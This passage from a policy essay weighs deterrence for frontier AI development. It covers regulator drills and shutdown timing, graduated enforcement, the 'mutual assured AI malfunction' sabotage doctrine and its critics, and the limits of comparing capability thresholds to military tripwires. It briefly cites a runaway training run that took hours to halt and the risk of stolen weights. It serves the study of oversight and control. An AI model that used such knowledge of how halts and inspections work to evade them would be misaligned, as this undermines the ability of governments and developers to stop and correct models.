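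A regulator could demonstrate both abilities in drills. With a company's help, it could plant breaches in the company's records and see how many its inspectors found. If they found eight out of ten, other developers would have good reason to estimate their own chance of being caught at about 80%. The regulator could also order a halt without warning and time how long it took. OpenAI took hours to stop its runaway training run in September 2026, and an outside authority that had never tried to stop a model would probably be slower.

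A drill can't prove that officials would act against a company whose products the government itself uses. The law can reduce this doubt by fixing the response in advance, as Amodei's proposed waiting period would. No official would have to confront the company to start the wait, much as Schelling thought the garrison left a leader no chance to decide to stay out.

Automatic responses are a problem when the tests are unreliable. If a test wrongly flags 10% of safe models and developers submit 20 safe models a year, about two will be halted needlessly, and companies will soon lobby for exceptions. Milder responses make such mistakes easier to tolerate. Writing mainly about international rules in the Perry World House collection, Miles Brundage argues that enforcement is more credible with a range of responses and a clear trigger for each. Brundage's examples include cutting off exports of advanced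 chips, switching chips off remotely, trade embargoes and, in extreme cases, military action. A company may doubt that a government would ban its main product for a year but believe that it would suspend the product for a week.

### Sabotage between states

No government can license another country's laboratories, so a threshold between states would have to be enforced in another way. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that rivals would enforce it through sabotage. They expect AI to surpass humans in nearly every field, and think that a country with sole control of such "superintelligence" could dominate or destroy its rivals, who would therefore disable the project before it was finished. They call this standoff mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War's nuclear standoff. The sabotage might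 start with cyberattacks that spoil a training run and escalate to missile strikes on data centres. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes that the threat alone might lead countries to police themselves.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) propose "intelligence recursion" as the main red line, meaning that a huge number of AI systems design the next generation without human help. They stress that under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a state would act first to stop a project it considered an imminent threat, whereas nuclear powers threaten to retaliate after an attack.

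MAIM is quite unlike a tripwire because a saboteur would have to choose to attack a country that may have nuclear weapons, whereas the garrison in Berlin was supposed to make war hard for an American president to avoid. Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that in 2018 the United States declared that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with a nuclear strike. The threat of retaliation might therefore deter the saboteur more than the threat of sabotage deters the developer.

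Critics also doubt that anyone could tell when a country had crossed the line. *Refining MAIM* (2025), by the policy team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), warns of "salami slicing", in which a country advances in steps too small to justify an attack. AI already helps researchers build better AI, and its share of the work can grow gradually until humans do almost none of it.

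Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a vague line can still deter. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a devastating cyberattack without saying how devastating it would have to be, and no rival has tried to find out. Laws also constrain people despite using undefined words such as "reasonable". If a rival did misjudge the line, it would learn this from a small act of sabotage. This is a fair answer to the demand for an exact line. But a cyberattack is an event, and the only uncertainty is how large it must be to bring a nuclear response. Gradual AI progress may never produce an event for the other side to respond to.

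The progress is also hard to see. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), by Jason Ross Arnold, describes two mistakes the United States might make. It might see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service, mistake this for a superintelligence project, and attack. Or it might watch the chips and data centres and miss a better algorithm. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a strong model that had cost much less to develop than its American rivals, and senior American officials said it had surprised them.

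Hendrycks and Khoja expect an intelligence recursion to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to notice the recursion. They also argue that the threat of sabotage would give states a reason to accept inspections. MIRI considers this circular, because a state would need inspections to know when to carry out the threat that is supposed to secure them. A state could avoid this problem by threatening to sabotage facilities it can already see, such as a rival's ordinary data centres, but it might then be threatening harmless projects.

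Sabotage might not work well enough to deter anyway. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only about 11% of the machines it could have. A developer whose training run is sabotaged can restart from a saved copy. MIRI reports that in exercises where teams played the United States and China, sabotage slowed AI projects but never halted them, though the sample was small. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that data centres are large, hot and hard to bury, and that a country would have to spend heavily to protect them. Even a determined racer would therefore lose time. That delay is valuable, but a government that believes world dominance is at stake may accept a long one.

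The most serious objection is that MAIM could start a war. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with each side searching the other's progress for signs of danger. Hendrycks and Khoja think the danger comes from the race itself, which would tempt states to attack one another with or without a doctrine. They believe that agreed steps of escalation, talks and inspections would make the situation safer. They are right that MAIM didn't create the danger, but that doesn't mean an open policy of sabotage would reduce it, especially before the inspections exist.

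Whether the analogy holds depends largely on how sudden and large the advantage from AI would be. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, expects it to arrive unevenly and in many small steps, with no single moment at which one country could seize control. James Fearon, writing in the Perry World House collection, doubts that advanced AI would let anyone escape nuclear retaliation. If either is right, a country that falls behind has less reason to risk war over a rival's data centre, and its threat of sabotage is less credible. Mazarr proposes that the two powers make their own societies more resilient and promise not to attack each other's AI projects. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also relies on resilience.

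In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney puts rough numbers on the argument: a 70% chance that China would expect a sole American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, a 60% chance that China would then sabotage American projects enough to delay them by six months, and a 60% chance that the United States would then back down. The chance that all three happen is about 25% (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6). These inputs are guesses, but they illustrate how a plan that depends on several fairly likely steps can still probably fail.

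### Where the comparison breaks down

A developer can cross a capability threshold without deciding to, whereas an army can't invade by accident. A model trained to write better software may also become better at hacking or at AI research. MIRI adds that developers can't reliably predict these gains, and that a model's abilities can grow after training as people find better ways to use it. Suppose a threshold is set at 100 points, a model starts at 80, and each update adds 4. The fifth update reaches the threshold, even though it is no bigger than the others and nobody chose to cross at that point.

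Deterrence can only influence choices, so a penalty for reaching a level of ability may come too late or punish a developer for a result it didn't intend. A penalty makes more sense when it applies to something the developer decides to do after a test, such as releasing the model, using it inside the company or training it further. MIRI would draw the line earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power. Outsiders can see a chip factory or a large data centre much more easily than a model's abilities. But computing power is a poor guide to danger, so a line based on it may stop harmless projects and miss dangerous ones.

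A company should also be easier for a government to control than an invading army. It has to obey the law where it operates, and officials can demand its records, question its staff and send in inspectors, none of which an enemy would allow. Military tripwires were meant for distant places that were hard to defend against a hostile power. A government can use stronger methods on a company in its own territory, such as requiring a permit before release.

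On the other hand, the government may not want to respond. An invader takes something from the defender, but an AI company offers its government tax revenue, military tools and an advantage over other countries. Officials who would have gone to war over Berlin might look for reasons to ignore a broken threshold, especially if they thought a foreign rival was close behind.

Finally, some losses can't be reversed. Slack argued that a small force can deter an invasion if the defender is strong enough to retake the territory later. Similarly, a government can order a developer to switch off a model that runs only on the developer's computers. But no later response can recover weights that the developer has published or a thief has copied, so the government needs the power to intervene before that happens.
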